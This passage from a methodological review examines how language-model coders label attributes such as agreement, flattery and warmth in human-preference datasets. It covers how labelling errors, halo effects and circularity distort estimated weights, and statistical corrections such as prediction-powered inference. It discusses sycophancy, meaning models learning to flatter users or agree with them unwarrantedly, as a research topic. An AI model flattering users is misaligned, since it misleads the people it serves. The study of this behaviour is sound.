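| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap, Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Gap, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
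|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +7.1 | +9.2 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +10.2 | +9.2 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +1.5 | +3.4 |

Ties were the most common result in all three datasets. Bhattacharjee and colleagues call the gaps weak and see them as evidence that human feedback does not broadly teach models to flatter.

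The gaps may understate the preference because many pairs are tied, and tied pairs carry no information about it. Excluding ties, people chose the more agreeable response 59% of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment. In the earlier study by Sharma and colleagues, the strongest single attribute raised a response's chance of winning to about 56%. That figure is only roughly comparable with the new ones because it holds other attributes constant, but the new preference for agreement is not obviously weaker than the earlier one.

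The case for a different explanation therefore rests on where the gaps occur. The next table gives them for several kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Contested, moral or interpersonal | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
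| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Unverifiable, about the user's own actions or work | +8.6 | +7.9 | −1.5 |

HH-RLHF fits the new explanation fairly well, with a gap of about 15 points when the user is right and 3.4 when the user makes an invalid moral claim. In Community Alignment, people slightly preferred the less agreeable response to such claims. But in Chatbot Arena, invalid moral claims have the largest gap in the table, although voters there slightly preferred the less agreeable response (−3.5) when users made invalid claims but were open to criticism. Bhattacharjee and colleagues say the preference for validation is concentrated where agreement is often appropriate, which describes HH-RLHF better than Chatbot Arena. Their more cautious conclusion, that the preference depends on the claims, the users and the annotators' instructions, fits all three datasets.

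The flag measures unwarranted agreement more directly. In HH-RLHF, the grader flagged only the chosen response in 8.8% of pairs and only the rejected one in 6.4%, a gap of 2.3 points before rounding. The gap was 2.0 points in Chatbot Arena and 0.1 in Community Alignment. The gaps are small largely because the grader flagged both responses or neither in at least 80% of pairs. When it flagged only one, people had preferred the flagged response 58% of the time in HH-RLHF and 55% of the time in Chatbot Arena. Some preference for unwarranted agreement therefore remains after the recoding, and in HH-RLHF it is about as strong as the preference for agreement in general.

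People also disliked being challenged inappropriately. In Chatbot Arena, this was 4.1 points less common in chosen responses than in rejected ones. With a label for agreement alone, this would look like a preference for agreement, when people may have been reasonably objecting to being wrongly corrected.

### What the recoding leaves unsettled

The gap was positive in every dataset with all three graders, but the graders often disagreed about individual pairs. Kappa between any two graders was only 0.29 to 0.41 on whether A was more agreeable, B was, or the two were equal, and 0.39 to 0.52 on the flag. The default grader, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, flagged 42% of responses, while the other two flagged 31% and 32%. Bhattacharjee and colleagues repeated the overall comparison with the other graders but not the breakdown by validity, which the new explanation depends on. Graders that disagree about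 which claims are invalid would put different pairs in each row of the table.

Some of the breakdowns are also based on little data. Among American annotators in Community Alignment, the gap was 10.1 points for invalid factual claims and 3.4 for valid ones, the reverse of what the explanation predicts. But the 10.1-point gap comes from 375 pairs, or only about 125 choices, so it doesn't refute the explanation.

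The changed conclusion can't be attributed to the codebook alone, because the researchers also used a different model, sample and scale from Sharma and colleagues and, unlike them, scored responses one at a time. Applying both codebooks to the same pairs with the same model would isolate the codebook's effect. The researchers also calculated the gaps without controlling for other qualities, such as length.

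Even a label that perfectly separated warranted from unwarranted agreement would not show what a reward model learns. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that if the users in a dataset are mostly right, agreement may be rewarded for good reasons, but a model trained on that data may still learn to associate agreement with reward in general. They did not train a model to test this. A simpler label that does not separate the two kinds of agreement could therefore predict a reward model's behaviour better, although the finer label is clearly better for judging the people who made the choices.

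### Near-perfect repetition with little validity

*Reproducibility is not construct validity* (Batzdorfer and Santagiustina, 2026) compared a model's scores for texts with survey answers from the same organisations and individuals. The data came from a European Commission consultation on regulating AI, held in 2020 and 2021. Of 857 submissions, 348 included both a free text and the relevant survey answers. A Qwen model scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and the importance of explainable AI. Across five runs, the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when the scores are identical, was above 0.99 for all three.

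The model's scores correlated with the survey answers at 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The scores also did not keep the three attributes separate. The model's rights score correlated almost as strongly with the survey answers on explainability (0.16) as with those on rights. It also correlated more strongly with the survey answers on safety than the model's safety score did (0.13 against 0.03).

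Much of this may come from a mismatch in wording. The prompt was about whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey question was about how concerned the respondent was. Nearly everyone who mentions a risk in a consultation also expresses concern about it, so the model's scores could not separate mild from strong concern. The audience probably mattered too. Business associations expressed more concern in their public texts than their survey answers suggested, and public authorities expressed less.

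Batzdorfer and Santagiustina treat neither measure as the truth, which seems right. A lobbying document may be a poor guide to its author's private views even if the coder reads it perfectly. The low correlations are good evidence that the two measures are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that the model misread the texts. (The study also covers only one model and one consultation.)

A coder could similarly confuse mention with degree when judging response pairs. Response B in the cactus pair also mentions daily watering, but only to advise against it. A coder that mistook discussing the user's belief for endorsing it could make the same error in every run.

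### Agreement through a shortcut

A model may also match human coders by relying on something that usually accompanies the concept. *Correct Codes for the Wrong Reasons?* (Pita, 2026) makes this argument in detail, but it contains no new data or tests and relies on other people's experiments.

In one of these, by Matz and colleagues, ChatGPT and human raters read transcripts of speed dates and judged how attracted the participants were to each other. The model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.21 to 0.35, but both sets of ratings correlated at only about 0.12 with whether the pairs exchanged contact details afterwards. Both the model and the humans took negative words as a sign of rejection, but in these conversations such words weakly predicted attraction.

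Pita also cites a study by Ashwin and colleagues, in which four models coded 2,407 interviews with Rohingya refugees and their Bangladeshi hosts. For 10 of the 19 codes, the models' errors were related to who was interviewed, for example whether the person was a refugee. A smaller model trained on the human labels had this problem with only one code, so the difficulty of the task can't fully explain it. Pita thinks the large models were responding to surface features of the interviews, but the study did not establish the cause.

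Pita proposes a remedy called "grain calibration". The researcher breaks a concept into small yes-or-no questions, has the model quote the passage that supports each answer, and combines the answers with an explicit rule. For agreement with the user, the questions might be whether the user states a belief, whether the response endorses it or acts on it, and whether the response is merely friendly. The researcher fits the rule to human labels and inspects its weights. If friendliness gets most of the weight, the model's labels are probably measuring friendliness rather than agreement, however often they match the human labels.

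Bhattacharjee and colleagues' grader already has part of this structure, since it labels the claim and the response separately and combines the two labels with fixed rules. It is unknown whether the full method improves validity, because Pita leaves the demonstration to a later paper. A quotation can show that an answer is plausible, but the model may still have arrived at it some other way. Fitting the rule to human labels also brings back the standard the method was supposed to improve on. Pita replies that researchers should judge the weights by the theory behind the concept as well as by how well the rule reproduces the labels.

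### Human labels are not a gold standard

Most social scientists who use language models as coders validate them in just one way. Desai and colleagues searched 2,143 papers published since 2022 in leading journals and found 27 that used language models to measure social concepts, in 50 separate tasks. Those papers reported no validation for eight tasks and only one kind for 28 of the other 42. In 39 tasks, their researchers compared the model's output with an accepted measure of the same concept, usually human labels. In 29 tasks, they named the concept in a word or short phrase and gave the model no further definition.

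One objection to relying on human labels is that people are fallible coders too, and a good deal of evidence supports it. For six of the tasks in the review, researchers did not report how well their human coders agreed, and one comparison used 50 of 68,000 posts. Nakamura and colleagues found that even attentive people disagree about ambiguous texts, and the speed-dating raters made the same mistake as the model. Desai and colleagues themselves warn that validating new measures only against earlier ones can reproduce the earlier measures' flaws.

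The objection makes matching human labels less valuable, but it doesn't support the model's labels where the two differ. Someone still has to reread the disputed pairs and decide whether the model, the people or the codebook is wrong. Researchers can also rely less on human coders by using texts whose differences they already know, as Rehani and colleagues did when they compared chatbots whose instructions were known. For response pairs, a researcher could write two equally firm corrections of the cactus owner, one warm and one cold, and see which the model labels as more agreeing. If it picks the warm one, it is measuring warmth. Passing this test would not guarantee good labels on real pairs, which are less clean.

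## How labelling errors distort the estimated weights

Mistakes in attribute labels generally don't cancel out, even when they are completely random. Depending on which responses the coder gets wrong, they can shrink a weight, inflate it, reverse its sign or move part of it to another attribute. Sharma and colleagues argued that errors in GPT-4's labels should not matter much because their dataset was so large, but its size would make the errors unimportant only if they cancelled out.

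### Errors unrelated to the choice

Suppose that half of all responses flatter the user, and that people choose flattering responses 55% of the time and other responses 45% of the time, a true difference of 10 percentage points. The coder correctly labels 80% of the flattering responses (its sensitivity) and 90% of the others (its specificity), and these rates are the same for chosen and rejected responses.

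Out of 1,000 responses, the coder labels 450 as flattering, of which 400 are and 50 are not. The 550 without the label include 100 flattering responses that it missed. The win rates are then:

with the label: (400 × 55% + 50 × 45%) / 450 ≈ 53.9%

without the label: (100 × 55% + 450 × 45%) / 550 ≈ 46.8%

Labelling errors put some responses from each group in the other, so the measured difference is 7.1 points instead of 10. Using a million responses would narrow the margin of error, but the measured difference would still be 7.1 points.

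Statisticians call this shrinkage attenuation. The textbook cause is classical error, which is random noise that averages zero and is unrelated to the true value or anything else in the analysis. Egami and Shin (2026), in *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels*, point out that errors in categories can't fully meet this definition. If a response is flattering, for instance, the only possible mistake is to label it as not flattering, so the error depends on the true value. But if the error rates don't depend on which output the person chose and the coder does better than guessing, the estimated effect of a single yes-or-no attribute still shrinks towards zero.

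Attenuation is worse for rare attributes. If only one response in ten is flattering, the same coder labels 170 of every 1,000 responses as flattering, 80 correctly and 90 incorrectly, and the 10-point difference shrinks to about 4.5 points.

Labelling errors also make attributes hard to compare. A program can count words without error, so length keeps its full estimated effect, while the estimated effect of an attribute that the coder often mislabels shrinks considerably. A ranking of attributes by weight therefore partly reflects how easy each one is to code. Models often disagree about which of two responses is more accurate, so a small weight on accuracy could mean that people care little about it or that the coder could not recognise it.

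### Errors that depend on the choice

Differential error is more dangerous because it can create an effect where none exists. Suppose that flattery has no influence on choices, so half of the chosen responses and half of the rejected ones are flattering. If a coder never labels a response as flattering when it isn't, but misses more of the flattery in rejected responses, flattery will appear to make a response more likely to be chosen.

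| | Chosen | Rejected | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses that are flattering | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| Share of these that the coder detects | 90% | 70% | |
| Responses labelled as flattering | 45% | 35% | 10 points |

The researcher sees a 10-point gap and concludes that people like flattery. With 1,000 pairs, the 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 6 to 14 points. With 100,000 pairs it runs from 9.6 to 10.4, so the larger dataset makes the researcher more confident in a false conclusion.

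The coder in this example labels 90% of responses correctly. If flattery occurs independently in the two responses of a pair, a logistic regression on these labels would give flattery a weight of about 0.42, when the correct weight is zero. The strongest attribute in the study by Sharma and colleagues had a weight of roughly 0.24. Labelling errors could therefore produce effects of that size, though this doesn't show that their weights are wrong.

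The opposite pattern can hide a real preference. If 56% of chosen responses and 44% of rejected ones were flattering, and the coder detected 70% of the flattering chosen responses and 90% of the flattering rejected ones, it would label about 39% of each group as flattering, and the 12-point gap would disappear.

The coder's errors can depend on which response people chose even if the coder isn't told the choice. This will happen if, for example, it finds more merits in the response it rates higher and people usually prefer the same one.

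High accuracy does little to prevent labelling errors from distorting the estimated weights. *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023) reports a simulation in which the coder was right 90% of the time, but the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only 40% of the time. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2026) cites a proof by Ludwig and colleagues that even a coder with 95% accuracy can produce a large bias if its errors are related to the other variables.

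### When attributes occur together

Mislabelling one attribute also changes the estimated weights of others. Suppose that agreeing with the user raises people's preference for a response by 10 points, and warmth has no effect. Half of all responses agree with the user, and 80% of those are warm, compared with 20% of the rest. The coder labels warmth perfectly, but its labels for agreement have the same sensitivity (0.8) and specificity (0.9) as in the first example.

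A linear regression that includes both labels gives agreement an effect of 5.5 points and warmth an effect of 3.7 points. The false effect of warmth comes from the responses in which the coder missed the agreement. Among responses labelled as not agreeing, 47% of the warm ones actually agree, compared with 5% of those that aren't warm. People choose the warm ones more often because of this missed agreement, and the regression attributes the difference to warmth.

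Even when labelling errors are unrelated to which output people chose, they can create false effects if the analysis includes several attributes. Controlling for a poorly coded attribute removes only part of its influence, and the analysis attributes the rest to other attributes correlated with it. An exact measure such as word count is especially likely to pick up the effects of attributes that are hard to code and tend to increase with length, such as thoroughness.

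Sharma and colleagues checked whether their data could separate the attributes. Their estimated weights for agreement with the user's stated views and with the user's implied views were negatively correlated, at about −0.3. A higher weight on one could make up for a lower weight on the other, so they reported the two as a single effect. The correlations between other weights were weaker, which they took as a sign that they had enough data. This check can show whether a regression can separate two sets of labels. It can't detect the problem in the warmth example, where a regression on a large dataset would easily separate the two sets of labels but still estimate the wrong effect for both attributes.

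### How often conclusions change

Most of the evidence on real labelling errors comes from social science, where the label is usually the outcome and the researcher compares two groups of texts. In preference research, the choice is the outcome and the label helps explain it. In both cases, the danger is that error rates differ between the groups being compared.

Ashwin, Chhabra and Rao (2023) gave an early warning in *Using Large Language Models for Qualitative Analysis can Introduce Serious Bias*, an earlier version of the study of Rohingya refugees and their hosts that Pita cites. Sociologists coded 789 of the study's interviews about parents' hopes for their eldest child, and ChatGPT and two versions of Llama 2 applied the same codes. Secular aspirations were about 1.2 times as common as religious ones in the sociologists' coding, but about three times as common in ChatGPT's.

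The choice of coder also changed some comparisons between groups. The sociologists' labels showed that refugees expressed low educational ambitions significantly more often than their hosts, while ChatGPT's labels showed a small, non-significant difference in the other direction. ChatGPT's labels also suggested that parents had lower ambitions for sons than for daughters, which the sociologists' labels did not support. These models are long out of date, and the interviews were machine translated into English, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models make such errors. It still shows why researchers should compare a coder's errors across groups as well as count them.

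In *Large Language Model Hacking*, which Xu and colleagues cite, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) measured the problem on a much larger scale by replicating 37 labelling tasks. They had 18 models label the texts, using five to seven prompts per task, which produced 13 million labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether Conservative manifestos in Britain contain more right-wing economic statements than Labour ones. For each hypothesis they ran one regression with human labels and one with a model's labels, and checked whether the conclusions matched.

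| Coder | False positives | Missed effects | Significant effect in the wrong direction | Average error in size, when otherwise correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 41% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 42% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 77% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | – |

The first column shows how often a coder's labels produced a significant difference when the human labels did not. The next two columns show how the coder performed when the human labels did produce one. With the two situations weighted equally, even the best models led to a wrong conclusion about 31% of the time.

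Random labels rarely create a false difference between groups, but GPT-4o's labels did so in about a quarter of cases. Much of its error must therefore have been related to the groups being compared. Some of these false positives are less serious because the human result was borderline, so a small change was enough to produce one. The false positive rate approached 70% in these borderline cases, but it was also high in the others.

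The usual signs of a good coder were only a limited guide to whether the conclusions would be correct. On one task, some combinations of model and prompt scored 93% on F1, a common measure of accuracy, but gave the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among the human coders was unrelated to the risk of a wrong conclusion. Passing the alternative annotator test, which compares a model with individual human coders, did not guarantee correct conclusions either.

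A dishonest researcher could choose among these models and prompts to produce a significant difference in 94% of the cases where the human labels showed none, and to reverse 68% of the real effects.

In *Benchmark Illusion*, Yang and Wang (2026) simulated a drug trial to show why a coder's accuracy is a poor guide to how much its errors distort an estimate. The drug's true effect on side effects was 1.0. A coder that made random mistakes and was right 85% of the time gave an estimate of 0.62. Two coders that were right about 94% of the time gave 0.37 and 1.43, because the first missed more side effects in treated patients and the second missed more in untreated ones.

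Eight models then recoded the texts from two published studies. In a trial of a reading programme, trained graders' scores of pupils' essays gave an effect of 0.44. The models' scores gave effects from 0.19 to 0.35, and the model that agreed best with the graders did not come closest to their result. The other study had found that Russian state television mentioned the country's officials more often in good economic news than in bad. Labels from two of the eight models reversed that finding. The original labels came from crowd workers, so they may not be right either, but a researcher who used only one model would not have known that the result depended on the choice of model.

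### Correcting the weights with a human-coded sample

Researchers can correct this kind of bias without having people code everything. In the flattery example with the false 10-point gap, suppose the model labels 10,000 pairs and people code a random 500 of them. People find flattery in 50% of both the chosen and the rejected responses, while the model found it in 45% of the same chosen responses and 35% of the same rejected ones. The model's figures are 5 points too low for chosen responses and 15 points too low for rejected ones. Adding these differences to its figures for the whole dataset gives 50% for both, which removes the false gap.

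Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. For an average, the formula is:

corrected average = average model label in the large dataset + average of (human label − model label) in the human-coded sample

The human-coded sample removes the bias, and the model's labels add precision. In the example, with 500 human-coded pairs alone, the estimate of the gap would be accurate to within about 6.2 points either way. Adding the model's labels reduces this to about 3.8 points, the same precision as about 1,300 human-coded pairs would give. The benefit is greater when the human-minus-model difference varies less from one response to the next.

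Egami and colleagues call their version design-based supervised learning. It corrects each label separately:

corrected label = predicted label + (R / π) × (human label − predicted label)

R is 1 if a person coded the response and 0 otherwise, and π is the probability that the response is selected for human coding. With 500 pairs out of 10,000, π is 0.05, so each human correction counts 20 times. If a person finds flattery where the prediction was 0, the corrected label is 20. This label stands in for about 20 similar mistakes among responses that nobody checked, so the average comes out right even though 20 makes no sense as a label for a single response.

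Researchers can't simply put these corrected labels into a regression that explains choices, because the formula is designed for labels that are the outcome. Egami and Shin give the version for labels that do the explaining. A logistic regression finds the weight w at which the following quantity, added up over all pairs, equals zero:

m(label) = label × [choice − σ(w × label)]

The choice is 1 if the person chose response A and 0 if they chose B. (With several attributes, the same condition has to hold for each of them.) The correction applies to this quantity instead of to the label:

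corrected m = m(predicted label) + (R / π) × [m(human label) − m(predicted label)]

In a preference study, the whole procedure would look like this:

1. A model labels every response pair.
2. The researcher draws a random sample of pairs, recording each pair's probability of selection. Human coders label the sample without seeing the model's labels.
3. A simple statistical model learns to predict the human label from the model's label and other information about the pair. The researcher divides the data into parts, so that the prediction for a pair never comes from a statistical model trained on that pair.
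4. The researcher fits the regression with the corrected quantity and calculates confidence intervals that allow for the small size of the human sample.

The prediction in step 3 can use the person's choice because the human sample corrects any bias this introduces. Without that correction, using the choice would normally be a serious mistake. Prediction-powered inference can also skip step 3 and use the model's labels directly. *PPI++* (2023) refines the method by adding a number, λ, that sets how much the model's labels count. At λ = 0 the analysis uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the original method. The software calculates λ from the data.

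These methods make no assumptions about how large or systematic the model's errors are, but they require a sample in which every pair had a known, nonzero chance of selection. Researchers may select more of the difficult pairs if they record the selection probabilities, but they can't use a set of pairs that someone picked because the differences were clear.

The human-coded pairs must also be new to the coder, as in a reliability test. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to train a prediction model and to correct it makes the model's errors look too small and makes the confidence intervals too narrow.

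### What the corrections cost

Human coding is the main burden. Small effects require a lot of it, and many gaps in preference data are only a few points wide. To estimate the gap in the flattery example to within one point, people would have to code more than 6,000 pairs, no matter how many the model labelled. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) gives formulas for planning the size of the human sample, and warns that researchers who treat predictions as human labels will plan samples that are too small.

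Baumann and colleagues tested the corrections on their 37 tasks. Mixing human labels with uncorrected model labels left the false positive rate at 30% or more. One correction reduced it to about the intended 5% with only 100 human labels, and design-based supervised learning also reduced it considerably. But the corrected analyses missed real effects much more often, by up to 60 percentage points. On average, using 1,000 human labels alone led to the fewest wrong conclusions, about 20%.

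The corrections did better in more recent work. In *Beyond Hard Labels*, Wang and Li (2026) used GPT-5.6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3-32B to code news sentences, online comments and reports of protests, asking each model for the probability of every category instead of a single label. With design-based supervised learning, the typical error in the regression estimates was 8% to 21% smaller than with the same human labels alone, for all three models on all three datasets. Matching that improvement with human labels alone would take roughly 20% to 60% more human coding, so the method is useful, but human coders are still very much needed. The results of the two studies differ partly because Wang and Li used newer models and measured the size of errors, while Baumann and colleagues counted wrong conclusions about significance.

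Wang and Li's figures also show that correction doesn't always bring an estimate closer to the truth. For the protest reports, the typical error was 3.4 to 4.0 points with the models' uncorrected single labels and 4.3 to 4.4 points after correction. The models made few harmful mistakes on this task, so correcting with a sample of 450 human labels added more error through random variation than it removed by reducing bias. Having people code more reports will shrink the corrected error but not the uncorrected bias. The researcher would also need human labels to know that the bias was small.

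### Using several imperfect coders instead

Egami and Shin propose a method for researchers who have no human labels they can trust. It needs at least three coders, who may be models or people and may all make mistakes. The method estimates each coder's error rate from the pattern of agreement among them.

With three coders and a yes-or-no attribute, there are eight possible combinations of labels, such as yes-yes-no. Their shares add up to 100%, so only seven are independent. There are also seven unknowns: how common the attribute is and, for each coder, how often it detects the attribute when present and how often it reports it when absent. Under the method's assumptions, the seven independent shares determine the seven unknowns. The researcher must also know that at least one coder says yes more often when the attribute is present, since otherwise "present" and "absent" could be swapped.

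Once the error rates are known, the method rescales each coder's labels (yes = 1, no = 0):

M = (label − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the coder in the first example, with a detection rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.1, a yes becomes 0.9 / 0.7 ≈ 1.29 and a no becomes −0.1 / 0.7 ≈ −0.14. Individual values look odd again, but they average exactly 1 for responses that have the attribute and 0 for those that don't. The method then combines the three coders:

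H = M₁M₂ + M₁M₃ + M₂M₃ − 2M₁M₂M₃

H has the same averages, and small mistakes in the estimated error rates affect it much less than they affect any single M. H then replaces the unknown true label in the regression, where m(1) gets weight H and m(0) gets weight 1 − H.

The method assumes that the coders' errors are independent once the true label and the recorded features of the text are taken into account. Including the features makes this more plausible. For example, if all three models make more mistakes on long responses, the researcher can include length among the features, along with an embedding of the text and the person's choice. Egami and Shin advise using models from different developers and varying the prompts. The researcher can treat models from one developer as a single coder, as long as there are at least three such groups. With four or more coders, the researcher can also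 test whether the pattern of labels fits the assumption, although passing the test doesn't prove that the assumption holds.

In a simulation that satisfied the assumption, the method's 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 95% of the time with three coders. When the researchers instead treated the majority label as correct, the intervals contained it only 2% of the time with three coders and 54% of the time with 15, so a majority vote among models does not remove the need for a correction.

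A test on real data, 1,412 online complaints to Chinese officials, gave less clear-cut results. The question was whether accusing prefecture-level officials of wrongdoing made a complaint less likely to be reported to higher authorities. As in preference research, the label was used to explain a yes-or-no decision.

| Labels used | Estimated effect | Share of 95% intervals that contained the expert result |
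|---|---|---|
| Experts, all complaints | −1.04 | – |
| One model at a time, uncorrected | −1.87 to −0.39 | 15% to 57% |
| Three models, combined by the new method | −0.84 | 86% |
| Models, corrected with 500 expert labels | −1.28 | 98% |

The new method did far better than any model alone. Its intervals covered the true value less than 95% of the time, which suggests that the models' errors were not quite independent.

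The assumption that models make errors independently is harder to defend for response pairs. If three models all mislabel warmth as agreement, their labels will often match, and the method will estimate that all three are accurate. The weight it reports for agreement will then be the weight on warmth. Adding a fourth model that makes the same error would not reveal the mistake. When researchers seriously doubt independence, Egami and Shin recommend collecting at least a small sample of human labels, which can be used to test the assumption directly and correct any remaining bias.

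### When the human labels are wrong

A correction based on human labels can only recover the weight that the same people would have produced by coding every pair themselves. If their labels are wrong, the corrected weight will be wrong too.

Suppose the human coders in the false-gap example share the model's tendency but make fewer errors, detecting 95% of the flattery in chosen responses and 85% in rejected ones. The correction will replace the model's 10-point gap with a 5-point gap, even though flattery still has no effect. The statistical procedure is valid, but more human coding will only narrow the confidence interval around 5. Random human errors also distort the estimate, by shrinking real gaps. If people recognised flattery no better than the coder in the first example, a perfect correction would give 7.1 points there instead of the true gap of 10.

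The correction formulas treat any difference between the human and the model as the model's mistake, even when the model is right, and nothing in the calculation would show this error. A reliability test would not reveal a misunderstanding that the human coders share. If the codebook has a single label for agreeing with the user, whether the user is correct or mistaken, the corrected weight will still mix the two cases.

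## How an explanation can become circular

An explanation is circular when its labels already contain the judgment they are meant to explain. In the cactus pair, response B is the accurate one, but a coder that liked response A better might label A as more accurate. If people tend to like the same responses as the coder, a regression on its labels will make it look as if people choose accuracy, when they only share the coder's tastes. Circularity often takes the form of differential error, but correct labels can also be circular if the attribute is just another name for being preferred.

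### When the coder sees the choice

A coder that knows which response won can choose reasons to fit the result. It can call A warm, clear and practical if told that the cactus owner chose A, or call B careful, honest and informative if told that she chose B. Both lists sound reasonable, but neither is evidence of why she chose as she did.

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, 2026) measured how easily information from outside a text changes a model's verdict on it. Five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared two summaries of the same document, chose the better one and explained the choice. In most of the experiments the summaries were paraphrases of each other, so there was no good reason to prefer either. The researchers told the models that one summary came from a language model and the other from older software. In one condition, they reversed the labels and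 asked again.

With an ordinary prompt, the models changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts after the reversal. Asking them to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding made almost no difference. A third prompt told the models to write notes with quotations on each criterion before giving any scores or verdict, and then to score the summaries from those notes alone. With this prompt, they changed only 5% to 22% of their verdicts. They also correctly labelled 82% to 94% of the paraphrases as ties, which they almost never did with the ordinary prompt.

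These source labels were not human choices, so the study doesn't show how often a coder would justify a choice it had seen. Under the ordinary prompt, misleading labels alone hardly moved the verdicts in the direction the labels favoured, so some of the later changes may have come from models treating a correction as a hint that their first answer was wrong. The models were also small, and Tapwal and colleagues report no confidence intervals. Still, a human choice hints more directly than a source label at which response is better, so it seems unwise to show a coder the choice.

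The coders in the sycophancy study, Feedback Forensics and WIMHF all labelled pairs without seeing the human choice. But the order of the responses can reveal that choice even if the researcher deletes the line naming the winner. HH-RLHF stores each pair as a "chosen" and a "rejected" response, so a researcher who passes them on in that order always puts the winner first. In *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of open models as judges, the models picked whichever response came first about 78% of the time. A coder with this bias would find more of nearly every attribute in the chosen responses. Putting the responses in random order stops their position from revealing the choice.

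Researchers can test for such leaks by randomly shuffling the choices and repeating the whole procedure, including the labelling. If the choices reach the coder, its labels will follow the shuffled choices, and the attributes will still seem to predict them. If nothing leaks, the attributes' weights will be close to zero. The shuffle has to come before any step that uses the choices, such as sorting responses into "chosen" and "rejected". Shuffling after the labelling can't detect a leak, because it breaks the link between labels and choices whether or not there was one.

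### When the coder's own preference colours its labels

Even when the choice is hidden from the coder, its overall judgment of the responses can influence its labels for separate attributes, which is called a halo effect. If people usually choose the response the coder judges to be better, its labels for an attribute will then predict their choices even if nobody cares about that attribute.

Suppose that formality has nothing to do with people's choices, so the more formal response wins half the time. The coder's own preference matches the human choice on 75% of pairs. On a share h of pairs, the coder copies that preference instead of judging formality:

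P(label matches choice) = (1 − h) × 0.5 + h × 0.75 = 0.5 + 0.25h

If h is 0.24, the response labelled as more formal wins 56% of the time. This 6-point advantage over an even split has nothing to do with formality, but a regression with the label as its only predictor would give it a weight of about 0.24.

The calculation assumes that the coder always picks one of the two responses, that it copies equally often whether or not its preference matches the human choice, and that the labels it doesn't copy are unrelated to the choice. It also covers only one attribute's association with the choice. In a regression with several attributes, the coder's preference would be divided among them.

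The false advantage grows with the share of copied labels and with how often the coder and the people prefer the same response:

| Share of labels copied | Coder's preference matches 65% of choices | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 points | 2.5 points | 4.0 points |
| 24% | 3.6 points | 6.0 points | 9.6 points |
| 50% | 7.5 points | 12.5 points | 20.0 points |

Comparing the labels with correct ones might not reveal the copying. If the coder's preference is unrelated to formality, half of the copied labels will be right by chance. A coder that copies 24% of its labels and gets the others right is therefore correct 88% of the time. In Feedback Forensics, the model also matched the human coders 88% of the time on which response showed more of a trait. Agreement at this level can't rule out a halo effect in the model's labels, though it doesn't show that there was one.

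Several studies have found patterns that copying would produce, though other causes could produce them too. Cao and colleagues found that models agreed much less about factual accuracy when they preferred different responses. In *Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), models compared responses on completeness, conciseness, style, safety and correctness, and also gave an overall preference. When the researchers added up the results for each chatbot evaluated, the style scores correlated perfectly with the overall scores. The models may have based their overall preferences on style, or they may have given higher style scores to the responses they preferred, and either could produce this correlation.

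*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo more directly, with hypotheses and methods fixed before data collection. Twelve models graded 977 Brazilian student essays on five skills, giving all five scores in one answer. A statistical model then removed the part of each score that the essay's overall quality and the grader's severity could explain. If a grader judges the skills separately, the remaining parts should be roughly uncorrelated. Their average correlation was 0.26, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across models.

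Whether this is worse than human grading depends on the comparison. The planned comparison was with trained raters who had graded English essays on other skills. They averaged 0.15, so the models seemed to show more halo, by slightly more than the margin set in advance. But the languages, essays and skills all differed, so Sunkavalli then had 11 of the models grade the same English essays on the same skills as the human raters.

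| English essays | Halo in models, median (range) | Halo in the two human raters |
|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 (0.07–0.36) | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 (0.27–0.58) | 0.53 and 0.59 |

On both sets, at least one human rater showed more halo than any model. This check is fairer but not decisive, because it was not part of the original plan and its results depend heavily on how halo is calculated. The same human raters had scored between 0.00 and 0.26 when Sunkavalli analysed them without the models. Sunkavalli considers the question unresolved.

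If human coders show as much halo effect as models, the corrections in the previous section may leave much of it in the weights.

Some evidence suggests that models can keep attributes apart. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models score 1,600 news summaries on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance, one criterion at a time. They then looked inside the models for features that were active mainly on summaries that experts had rated well, or mainly on ones they had rated badly. Each criterion had its own set of features. Experts also distinguished between the criteria, while crowd workers rated all four almost interchangeably. However, simple classifiers trained on the internal features usually matched the expert ratings better than the models' scores did, so the scores didn't always make full use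 of the information inside the models.

People can also judge attributes separately from which response is better, at least when the differences are plain. In one pair from the study by Cao and colleagues, all seven people agreed on which response was more qualified and which was more direct, but split five to two on which was better.

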